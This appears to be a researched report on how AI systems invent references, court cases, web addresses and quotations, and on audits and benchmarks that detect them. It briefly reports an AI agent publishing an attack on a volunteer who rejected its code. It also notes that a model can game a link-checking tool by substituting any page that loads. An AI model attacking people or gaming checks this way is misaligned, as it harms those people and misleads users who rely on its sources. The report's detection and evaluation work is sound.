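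A model can also hold back by citing fewer sources. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, an audit of ten models by the engineer M.Z. Naser, found that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini invented references at the lowest rate. Given the same prompts, GPT-5-mini wrote 3,555 references, while one of Meta's models wrote 8,952. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5-mini to cite only when it is confident.

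### Why studies report such different rates

In Naser's audit, rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Xu and colleagues tested 13 models on 40 fields of computer science and found rates from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. GPT-5 had a rate of 50.9% in their test, more than four times what Naser found for GPT-5-mini. The smaller model is unlikely to be so much better at citing the literature, so most of the gap probably comes from differences between the tests.

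| Test | What the researchers asked for | What counted as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | One reference to fill a gap in a biomedical passage | No matching title in four indexes |
| Naser | At least eight papers on a topic, or five chosen from a supplied list | A combined score for title, authors and year below 80 out of 100 |
| Xu and colleagues | 10, 20 or 30 papers from a field of computer science | A best title match of 0.9 or less |

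Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, whereas Xu and colleagues required a fixed number. Naser's rates also appear to include references that models picked from a supplied list. When models had to recall papers themselves, the rate was 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classic work, but it was only 41.7% across all 69,557 references. The remaining references must have had a much lower rate, as they would if models picked them from a list of real papers.

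The scoring matters just as much. Naser's score gives 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and the year. A real title with the right year and entirely wrong authors gets 80 points and counts as real. A reference that scores between 65 and 79 counts as invented, but another model searched the web for 75 of these and judged 71 to be real. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 cuts Claude Haiku 4.5's rate of invented references from 56.8% to 22.8% and the overall rate from 41.7% to about 17%. These lower rates may be too low, since a reference with the right authors and year can reach 65 points even if its title shares only about 42% of its words with the real one. The best estimates are probably between the rates at the two thresholds.

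All three studies tested DeepSeek-V3.1. It invented references at a rate of 14.2% in Xu and colleagues' test and 28.9% in Naser's, or 14.0% with the lower threshold. In Topaz and colleagues' test, it gave a verifiable reference only 45.4% of the time. A model can stick to famous papers when it may choose any in a field, but filling a gap in a particular passage requires a paper on a specific point.

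Models invent recent references more often than old ones. In Xu and colleagues' test, models had invented 27.6% of the references they dated to 2000 and 98.8% of those they dated to 2025, a year that the training text of most of these models could barely have covered. The rate also varies by subject. Naser found that models invented 26.6% of references in artificial intelligence and language processing and 50.1% in structural engineering, which has fewer papers freely available online. He also cites an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression but 28–29% on less familiar disorders.

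All these results are for references that models gave from memory. Xu and colleagues also tried turning on web search and saw no consistent improvement. However, they used a third-party service and warn that the setting may not have activated the developers' own search tools, so this is poor evidence that search doesn't help. The newest model in the three studies dates from May 2026, and later models may well do better.

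Naser concludes that models invent references only when someone asks for references, because 3,030 responses to questions without such a request contained none. But the instructions for those questions told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows that the models followed instructions, not how often they add invented sources that nobody asked for.

### Detecting inventions by asking again

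Naser proposes two ways to spot invented references without searching an index. One is to put the same request to several models. Titles that only one model gave matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles from two models and 95.6% for titles from three or more. The other is to ask one model the same thing three times. References that appeared once were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared at least twice.

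Both work because a model gives a famous title the same way on each attempt, while an invented title is one of many plausible titles, so the model produces a different one when it tries again. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the references that recurred most across their runs were to famous papers, such as the one that introduced U-Net, a widely used method for analysing medical images.

The figures may overstate how well the first method works. If they include the requests in which every model chose from the same list of papers, the models would have agreed on real papers because of the list rather than memory. Both methods also discard many real but obscure papers, which are often the ones a researcher needs help finding. For a single reference, searching for the title is quicker and more reliable.

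Asking a model whether a reference is real works much worse. Xu and colleagues gave each of their 13 models 100 references, half of them valid, and the models averaged 38% accuracy. A model that called everything valid would have scored 50%. Only Baidu's ERNIE beat that, by rejecting 94 of the 100 references, including 44 valid ones.

### Invented references in published papers

An invented reference can reach people who have never used the assistant that wrote it. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to measure this, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers.

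Some references failed to match any index long before ChatGPT, because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, and that share was fairly stable until late 2022. The researchers treated it as a baseline and counted only the excess, without trying to decide whether each reference was invented. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

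The study estimates 146,932 invented references for all of 2025. It calls this conservative because its method ignores references that give a real title with false details. The data end in August, so the total assumes that the trend continued for the rest of the year. It also assumes that ordinary matching failures stayed at their old level, which might not be true if, for example, researchers now cite more material that indexes don't cover. The link with AI is still fairly convincing, because the excess of unmatched references was larger in fields and papers whose wording showed more signs of AI assistance.

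Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones, which suggests that authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all. Small teams and less experienced authors were more likely to include invented references. When these references named real researchers, they tended to credit people who were already prominent. The researchers named had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references.

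Topaz's group took a stricter approach in a research letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the group examined 97.1 million references that had identifiers, in papers added to PubMed Central since January 2023. The software compared each reference with the record its identifier led to, then searched four indexes for the titles that didn't match. It found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were invented, each tailored to the topic and credited to real urologists.

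The share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). According to the Lancet letter, some of these papers looked like the work of paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, rather than the result of careless AI use. Two authors, for instance, had written 11 papers together in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 invented references.

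Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what the Lancet audit found in just over three years. The Lancet audit left out nearly 29 million references without a usable identifier, and an invented reference may well have none. According to Practical Neurology, the Lancet group also estimated how many of its flags were correct (91%) but not how many inventions it missed. The Lancet count is therefore close to a minimum, while Zhao and colleagues' larger figure depends on their baseline.

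Smaller audits with manual checks also found an increase. Xu and colleagues looked at 56,381 papers from eight leading conferences on machine learning and computer security. On average, the share with an invalid reference rose from 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

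The figures for earlier years show that people produce bad references too. Sixteen of the papers in Xu and colleagues' collection cite a machine learning paper called AugMix under a slightly wrong title, an error the team traced to the "cite" button on the website that hosts the paper. Researchers copy references from such buttons and from one another, and they can copy an invented one just as easily. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar for works that exist only because other papers cite them. Their own software accepts a title if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so an invented title that enough authors copied would pass the check.

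### What preprint servers and journals do about them

Existing safeguards catch only some of these references. arXiv's moderators reject a disproportionate share of the papers that contain them, although checking reference lists isn't their job. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the invented references still get through. Peer review also removes few of them. Among invented references in 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that journals later published, 85.3% remained in the published version. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

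Academic venues have begun to penalise invented references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, cite a report in *Nature* that researchers who use them face a ban from arXiv. They also write that final checks for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 already accepted papers. The organisers issued a statement on rejecting such papers.

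The Lancet letter recommends that journals check references automatically before peer review, screen papers they have already published, and correct or retract those whose conclusions depend on invented sources. Topaz told the news site ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his group had flagged remained uncorrected.

Automatic checks would need better software or a lot of human help. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. At the same rates, if it checked 10,000 arXiv references, of which about 39 might be invented, it would catch about 38 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be right. The test used only three documents, and other papers might produce fewer false alarms, but a journal could not reject a paper based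 on such a flag.

### Invented cases in court

Court cases should be easier to check than papers, because a legal citation identifies a specific case. "28 F.4th 742" means page 742 of volume 28 of the *Federal Reporter*, fourth series, and anyone with a legal database can see which case is there. Lawyers have still cited invented cases in court filings. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, traces the problem to *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York in which a brief written with AI cited seven cases that didn't exist. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that more than 220 such matters came before the federal courts in the first three months of 2026.

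The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order disciplining two immigration lawyers, describes how one of these filings came about. Law graduates who weren't yet licensed wrote the firm's briefs. The firm prohibited AI, but the lawyers didn't normally check the citations. One brief, in an asylum case, cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder", and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers didn't point out these errors in their reply.

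One of the two lawyers discovered that the cases were missing while preparing for the hearing. The firm then told the court that the citations were typing errors and asked to replace them with two real cases with similar names, *Udo v. Garland* and *Lai v. Holder*. That made matters worse, because the real cases didn't support the brief either. The brief had cited "Eduardo" to show that reports on conditions in a country can back up an asylum seeker's fears. *Udo* mentions such reports once, to say that those in an earlier case had "little probative value". The new error was also harder to detect, because readers would have had to read the cases rather than just look up the citations.

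At the hearing, the judges asked repeatedly whether AI had produced the errors. The lawyer who appeared denied it several times before conceding it was possible. The court later found "Eduardo v. Garland", with the same volume and page number, in another of the firm's briefs. An invented source can therefore recur, perhaps because someone copied it from one brief to the next. Once people start reusing what a model wrote, finding a source in several documents is weaker evidence that it exists.

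The clients won their appeal despite the invented cases, but the court fined their lawyers and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The lawyers broke the rules by signing and filing a brief with false citations, and the judges stressed that using AI was not the offence. The court said it might have been more lenient if the lawyers had admitted the cause at once.

Other courts have held whoever signs a filing responsible for it. *The Volokh Conspiracy (2026)*, a legal blog, quotes an order from the Sixth Circuit that no filing should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified". The federal court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers whose names were on two defective filings had broken the rule on signatures, but it did not punish one of them further.

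The penalties vary widely. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500, partly for her lack of candour, after she failed to check a reply brief drafted with AI. In a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides cited invented cases and the judge removed all four lawyers, according to the law firm Steptoe. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York lawyer's false citations ended the case for his side, and that he then had to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who exposed them. D.C.'s highest court struck out a brief that cited four nonexistent cases but was unsure how much further it could go, according to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.’s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*.

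Lawyers who use specialist legal software still need to check its output. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, lists a California case from May 2025 in which lawyers used two legal research products and Google's Gemini. Their brief contained invented cases and false quotations, and the two firms involved had to pay $31,100.

Judges' orders name invented cases to explain what was wrong, so a search for one of those cases can return a result. Companies that run legal databases now have a process for handling such citations, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Ninth Circuit puts the names of nonexistent cases in quotation marks to separate them from real ones, so a lawyer who searches for "Eduardo v. Garland" and finds a result still has to read it to see whether the case is real.

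## Invented web addresses

A web link may fail because it was invented or because it is out of date. In April 2026, Delip Rao, Eric Wong and Chris Callison-Burch published an audit that tries to tell the two apart.

### Telling a stale address from an invented one

When a program requests a web page, the server sends back a three-digit status code. A 200 means that the server delivered something, a 404 that it has no page at that address, and a 403 that it refuses access. The audit used these codes as follows:

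1. Request the page. If the request succeeds, the address is live.
2. If the server returns a 403, set the address aside, because many publishers refuse automated requests for pages that people can open.
3. For any other error, look for a copy in the Wayback Machine. If there is a copy from any date, the address is stale. If there is none, count it as invented.

Suppose an assistant cites a town council's page on flood defences. The server returns a 404, but the Wayback Machine has a copy from 2021, so the page existed and the address is stale. The assistant also cites a news article, giving an address that consists of a newspaper's domain, a date in May 2023 and the words "council-approves-flood-wall". This address also returns a 404, and the Wayback Machine has no copy, so the audit would count the address as invented.

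Rao and colleagues also released a free tool, *urlhealth*, that runs the test. Its page on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, describes a more cautious rule. The tool labels an address "likely hallucinated" only if the server returns a 404 and the archive has no copy. It labels an address "unknown" after any other error.

### Results for ten systems

The audit covered ten AI systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, using answers they had already given to a set of 100 research tasks. The share of addresses that were invented ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the systems. The rate was 10.7% for the two deep research agents and 4.8% for the eight models that search the web before answering. With only two agents, the gap may reflect those products more than deep research in general. For four of the ten systems, no dead link had an archived copy, so the audit counted all of their dead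 links as invented.

The audit's abstract gives 53,090 addresses for this part of the work, but the counts in its results table add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably includes addresses from all 23 systems whose answers were in the dataset. The rates above come from the smaller set.

Three of the 13 excluded systems had invention rates of 100%. Rao and colleagues left them out because the pattern suggested that these systems had not searched the web. A fault in the data could explain the rates, but the systems may also have made up every address, in which case the researchers excluded the worst cases from their audit.

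In a second part of the audit, the researchers put 2,177 questions written by experts to three models and collected 168,021 addresses. Stale and invented links together made up 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's links, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's and 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Across the three models, the rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. GPT-5.1's figure includes 15,273 links to Reddit, which limits bulk requests. The researchers counted them all as live because the ones they tried individually worked. Without them, GPT-5.1's rate would be 10.4%.

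This second part is probably weak evidence about invention. According to the audit's appendix, the addresses came from the search records that each company's software returns to developers. OpenAI's records list the sources consulted, and Anthropic's contain the search results. GPT-5.1 has about 39 addresses per question in this data, compared with 11 in a later experiment where it proposed its own citations. If a search engine supplied an address, the model can't have made it up, even if the page is now dead and the archive has no copy.

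### How far to trust the archive test

Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable for dead links because some of the addresses they set aside as unknown were also dead. They opened 600 of these in a full browser, and 11% were dead. The rest either worked or belonged to running sites that blocked access.

The count of invented addresses includes any real page that vanished before the Wayback Machine copied it. The researchers acknowledge this but expect their errors to lean towards undercounting. The browser check shows how many unclear addresses were dead, but it can't show whether a dead address had once worked.

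The archive misses many pages, so a dead link without an archived copy isn't necessarily invented. *Archiving URLs* mentions an older count in which only half of the dead links were available in sources like the Internet Archive. Suppose a system gives 100 dead links, and 30 have an archived copy. If the archive holds half of all vanished pages, 60 of the links led to real pages that have since vanished, and the other 40 are invented. Counting every link without a copy as invented would give 70.

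The same reasoning makes the result for the four systems more convincing than the overall rates. If these systems had cited many real pages that later vanished, the archive should have had copies of some of them. However, a software error could produce the same pattern. The researchers used pattern matching to extract these addresses from the text of the answers, and if this cut off the last few characters of an address, the shortened address would be dead and have no archived copy.

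Checking status codes can also miss invented addresses, because some servers return a 200 for pages that don't exist, often with an error message or the site's homepage. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested random strings of 16 characters on 1,507 websites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned a 200. If models invent addresses on similar sites, about one in eight of those addresses would appear live. Zhang also tested 4,795 addresses that earlier AI systems had cited. By status code alone, 11.8% were dead. The share rose to 16.0% when Zhang also counted pages that returned a 200 but contained an error message, a placeholder or a different page.

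A checker can catch many of these cases by requesting a random address on the same site and comparing the two responses. In Zhang's data, 133 of 170 false successes closely matched the site's response to a second random address.

A working address can also lead to the wrong document. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave in answers to open questions in biomedicine. Only 0.7% failed to resolve, but an AI judge found that 15.9% of the rest led to the wrong paper, and a judge from another model family put the figure at 10.6%. One agent wrote that a Covid vaccine had remained about 91% effective and gave a PubMed number that belongs to an ophthalmology study. The efficacy figure was roughly right, and the agent had named the right trial. PubMed numbers its records more or less consecutively, so a wrong number will usually open some paper.

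### Comparing citations with the search log

A better test uses the system's record of its searches. If an address appears in the search results, the model didn't invent it. Otherwise, the model may have remembered it, copied it from the user's message or from a page it opened, or made it up.

Outsiders rarely see these records. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, got them through European data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The researchers recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who donated 171,264 conversations. They compared the cited addresses with the search results and also ran an archive test modelled on the one by Rao and colleagues. ChatGPT's 168,510 citations divide up like this:

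| Result of the archive test | In the search results | Not in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads | 137,217 | 7,930 |
| Unclear | 16,607 | 845 |
| Gone, with an archived copy | 2,566 | 68 |
| Gone, no archived copy | 3,190 | 87 |

Amani and colleagues label every address in the bottom row "hallucinated", which is 2.00% of the addresses in the search results and 0.97% of the others. But ChatGPT can't have invented the 3,190 addresses that its search tool gave it. Most were probably real pages that later disappeared, since some of the conversations were years old. So about 97% of the addresses that the archive test flagged were not invented by the model.

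In the table, 2,566 of the 5,756 dead addresses in the search results had an archived copy, which puts the archive's coverage at about 45%, close to the older figure of half. At that rate, the 68 stale addresses in the right-hand column imply about 84 more vanished pages with no copy, which would account for nearly all of the 87. The number of invented addresses could be higher than this suggests, because many of the addresses in that column were Wikipedia pages, which the archive probably covers unusually well. Even if ChatGPT invented all 87, they would be about one in 1,900 of the addresses it cited.

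These figures cover only answers for which ChatGPT searched the web, and systems that can search often don't. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied about 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models and found that 34% of Gemini's responses and 24% of GPT-4o's fetched nothing from the web. Any address in such a response has no matching log entry, and one would expect most invented addresses to appear in these responses.

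Some evaluations now require agents to submit a log of every page they visited. *The Hard Part Comes After Search (2026)* presents one such test. When a task calls for source links, the evaluators check that the links appear in the log. This is stricter than checking them against search results, since a system can cite a result without opening it.

### Newer models and news searches

The ten systems in the audit by Rao and colleagues date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem to invent fewer addresses. Amani and colleagues also sent 1,000 prompts to models released in 2026. GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.3 cited 11,730 addresses in total, and all but 50 were in the search results. The archive test flagged 128 addresses as hallucinated, but only one was missing from the search results. The low number of invented addresses may be due more to the design of the software than to the honesty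 or skill of the models. Anthropic's search tool, for example, attaches addresses to the answer itself, which leaves little chance for the model to generate a false one.

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test of deep research agents, which had the highest rates in the audit. It ran 14 models as research agents on questions that required several sources. Among the 11 leading commercial models, the share of links that worked ranged from 94.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.4. The share was much lower for two open models, Llama 4 Maverick (80.8%) and OSS-120B (83.9%). The test counts blocked pages as failures and doesn't separate stale addresses from invented ones, so the commercial models' invention rates were probably well below 6%. However, the researchers used their own agent, not the companies' research products, so the results don't show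 directly that those products have improved.

The worst published figures are for citations of news articles. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search engines cite news articles and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. According to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*, over half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 had made-up or dead links that led to error pages. *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time* (Nolan, 2025) gives an overall error rate of more than 60%, but that isn't a rate of bad links.

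The Tow Center's figure for Gemini and Grok 3 isn't directly comparable with the others, because it counts responses instead of addresses and combines fabricated and broken links. News may also be an unusually hard case. If publishers block AI companies' crawlers, a model might have to guess an address from a headline, and news addresses follow patterns that make plausible guesses easy. The test is now more than a year and a half old, and someone should repeat it with current systems.

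### Giving a model a tool to check its links

Rao and colleagues also had three models use urlhealth to check and correct their citations while answering 435 of the expert questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% in one model, from 6.1% to 0.1% in another and from 4.9% to 0.8% in the third.

The same passage gives separate rates for "likely hallucinated" addresses: 0.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.8% for GPT-5.1. These are most likely shares of all the addresses a model proposed, apparently including those it dropped after a warning, while the dead-link rates describe the final answers. That would explain how GPT-5.1's rate can be 1.8% when invented addresses are a subset of dead links and no model ended with more than 0.8% dead. For GPT-5.1, 2.4% of the proposed addresses were stale or likely invented, but only 0.6% of those in its final answers were dead.

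The improvement is real but a little smaller than it looks, because the tool returned "unknown" for about a fifth of the addresses from Claude and GPT-5.1 and a tenth of those from Gemini. If 11% of these "unknown" addresses were dead, as in the browser check, another 1–2% of all addresses were dead links that the tool couldn't detect. A model can also pass the tool's check by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, even if that page doesn't support the claim.

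The remedy also works only if the model acts on the warnings. In an early trial, the small model GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged. Some questions took up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still dead, including 48 that were probably invented.

Ordinary software could delete flagged addresses without involving the model. Rao and colleagues suggest going further by letting a system give only the addresses of pages it has visited. That would prevent invented addresses, but it would also remove correct ones that the model gives without visiting the page. In the donated ChatGPT conversations, 7,930 of the 8,930 addresses missing from the search results led to pages that loaded.

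## Invented quotations and claims that the cited source does not support

A working link can lead to a page that doesn't contain what the assistant attributes to it. Quotations are the easiest content to check because software can search the source for the exact words.

### Matching a quotation against its source

The simplest way to check a quotation is to convert it and the full text of the source to lower case, remove punctuation and line breaks from both, and search the source for the quotation as one unbroken string. An invented ten-word sentence will almost never match by chance, but genuine quotations often fail to match for harmless reasons.

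If a quotation contains an ellipsis, the software has to split it there and find the pieces in the source in the same order. It should also check that the pieces are close together, because phrases from different chapters can combine into a statement the author never made.

Scanned pages and PDFs can also make a search miss an accurate quotation. Scanning software may read "rn" as "m", which turns "modern" into "modem". In one Delaware court order from July 2026, a sentence runs from page 5 to page 6, so the text extracted from the PDF has several footnotes and a page header between "meet and confer" and "before alerting the court". A simple search for the whole sentence would fail.

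A checker can allow for such errors with a similarity score like the one used for paper titles, but a score that is good enough for a title is too low for a quotation. The same Delaware order contains the sentence "A fictitious citation is not 'existing law.'" Without punctuation, it has 41 characters. Leaving out "not" would reverse its meaning, but 37 characters would still match, for a score of 74/78, or 0.95. It is safer to accept the letter swaps that scanners typically make and flag any whole word that is missing or added.

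A quotation can match its source word for word and still mislead. The order describes the use of generative AI in court filings as "not inherently problematic", provided that the lawyer carefully checks the output. If a quotation stopped at "problematic", its wording would be accurate, but it would omit this condition.

A translated quotation can't match the original character by character, so someone has to find the original passage and judge whether the translation is fair. This is much closer to checking a paraphrase than an exact quotation. An assistant can make this easier by also giving the original words.

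If a quotation doesn't appear in the full text of the cited source, it is probably invented. A checker that has only the abstract or a different edition can't conclude much from a missing quotation, so it should report "text unavailable" separately from "not found".

Interviews often leave no public text to search, so the checker has to ask the speaker, who may be invented. In June 2026 the digital rights group EFF complained that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five supposed EFF experts, none of whom exist.

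### A correction that removed only the quotation marks

The Delaware order *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026) shows that deleting the quotation marks around an invented quotation can be enough to get it past a search for its words. Lori Will, a judge in the state's Court of Chancery, wrote the order after a lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with generative AI. On 27 January 2026, the other side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the brief. The lawyer filed a corrected version the next day, but Will found that he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis".

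In her example, the corrected brief still cited a 2002 case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others) almost always have financial interests aligned with those of the organisations they serve. The case is real, but it concerns the use of company money for personal benefit and does not state that principle. The lawyer nevertheless told the court that his authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced".

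Removing the quotation marks turned the fabricated quotations into misattributed claims. Quotation-matching software would have flagged the first brief but not the second. The correction made the error harder to detect, as happened when the immigration lawyers replaced invented cases with real ones. An evaluation that counted only invented quotations would also record the change as an improvement.

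The lawyer was unusually well placed to avoid the mistake. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of the AI search tool he had used to draft and condense arguments. He assigned the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the sources himself. In November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not penalize the firm, which had a policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in AI ethics.

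Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor whose filing contained fabricated quotations and misstated rulings. The prosecutor told the court he had filed a draft by mistake and didn't mention AI. In both cases the invented quotations appeared alongside misstatements of the law, so a quotation that doesn't match its source is a good reason to read the whole source.

### Invented quotations in the press

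In February 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular charting software. Shambaugh had rejected code submitted by an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article attributed quotations to his blog, but Shambaugh said he had never written them. Ars Technica retracted the article and said in its *Editor's Note* (2026) that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

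In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Dupré relays the reporter's account that he was working with a fever and using an experimental tool, built on Claude Code, to extract exact quotations. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with what he called a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* adds that Shambaugh's blog blocks AI crawlers and says ChatGPT made up the quotations.

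The two accounts differ on how close the words were to Shambaugh's meaning, but either way they didn't belong in quotation marks. Anyone could have caught the error by opening the blog in a browser and searching for the words. An automated checker might have missed it, because the site could have blocked the checker too. The difference between "text unavailable" and "not found" matters in that case, because a checker that let unreadable sources pass would have approved the article.

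Shambaugh noticed the fabrication because he read the story, but others go unnoticed for longer. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a journalism fellow at the publisher Mediahuis used fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts. He attributed some of them to people he said had contributed to an issue of the Review, but none of those people appeared in it.

### What it means for a source to support a claim

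Most claims in AI answers aren't quotations, so a checker needs a rule for deciding whether a source supports a statement that is worded differently. In 2021 Hannah Rashkin and colleagues at Google proposed a rule called "attributable to identified sources". A statement meets it if a typical reader would agree that "according to the source, the statement is so".

By design, the standard doesn't require the statement to be true, so the claim that bees power computers is attributable to the April Fool's story. A reader must also be able to understand the statement. "He shared it in 1973" can't be checked until someone works out from the rest of the answer that it means "Karl von Frisch shared the Nobel Prize in 1973".

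In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang of Stanford University ran a similar test on four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. Human judges found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the generated sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. The first figure is lower partly because sentences without a citation were counted as unsupported.

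Long sentences are also harder to support in full. If each sentence made two independent claims and sources supported 72% of claims, only about 52% of sentences would be fully supported. Newer tests therefore usually break answers into smaller pieces.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose an assistant writes, "Von Frisch, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize, showed that honeybees give directions by dancing", and cites the 1967 English edition of his book. The book supports the claim about dancing, but it can't support the claim about a prize he received six years later. Labeling the whole sentence either supported or unsupported would not be quite right.

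The second step is to fetch the source. An influential earlier method, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), has a language model search Google up to five times for each claim and decide whether the results support it. But the model reads only the short snippets in the search results. A snippet may leave out the table or footnote that a claim depends on, so SAFE can reject a well-supported claim. It can also accept a false claim because a few ambiguous words seem to support it. In addition, SAFE tests whether something on the web supports the claim rather than whether the cited source does.

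Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, built a benchmark with a judge that reads full texts. For each claim, the judge works as follows:

1. A language model extracts the claim from the answer, along with the source cited for it.
2. A planner searches for the source and for other evidence. It can search up to five times, and each time it typically opens at most two web pages and one PDF.
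3. Another model selects the passages most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists and has the right details, and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web takes over.

One model under test wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists and the model described it correctly, so the reference passed. The content failed, because the paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time.

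CiteAudit, another benchmark from 2026, checks citations in scientific papers in similar stages and divides the work among several cooperating AI agents.

### How well the judge agrees with people

To test their judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The checking took about ten hours because the students had to understand the papers first. The researchers then compared three automatic judges with the labels the students agreed on.

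| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues' judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| The two students with each other | 93.5% | 92.5% |

All three judges found it harder to tell whether a source supports a claim than whether the source exists. With so few claims, the 87.9% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and possibly more because the claims came from only ten answers. It therefore isn't certain that reading full texts worked better than reading snippets.

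Agreement on content also doesn't show whether the judge overcounts or undercounts unsupported claims. If the judge is wrong about 12% of claims and labels 30% unsupported, the true figure could be anywhere from 18% to 42%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but the judge can still detect large ones.

The most likely systematic error is that the judge calls a supported claim unsupported. This can happen if the third step misses the relevant passage, since fifteen hundred words is a small part of most papers.

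### What HalluHard found

HalluHard contains 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. The model under test answers each one, then answers two follow-up questions from another model playing the user. Every question outside coding comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the questions in each of the three subjects with citations and checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per model in each subject. They used all 200 coding questions, for which the judge looked for software packages and functions that don't exist instead of checking citations.

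A claim counts as a failure if either its reference or its content fails. Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest failure rate, 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, which reasons before answering, had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without.

In the paper's results for research questions, search cut Opus 4.5's reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

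These figures overlap, because a paper that doesn't exist can't support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the total failures leaves the claims with a sound reference and unsupported content:

| Model | Reference fails | Only content fails | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
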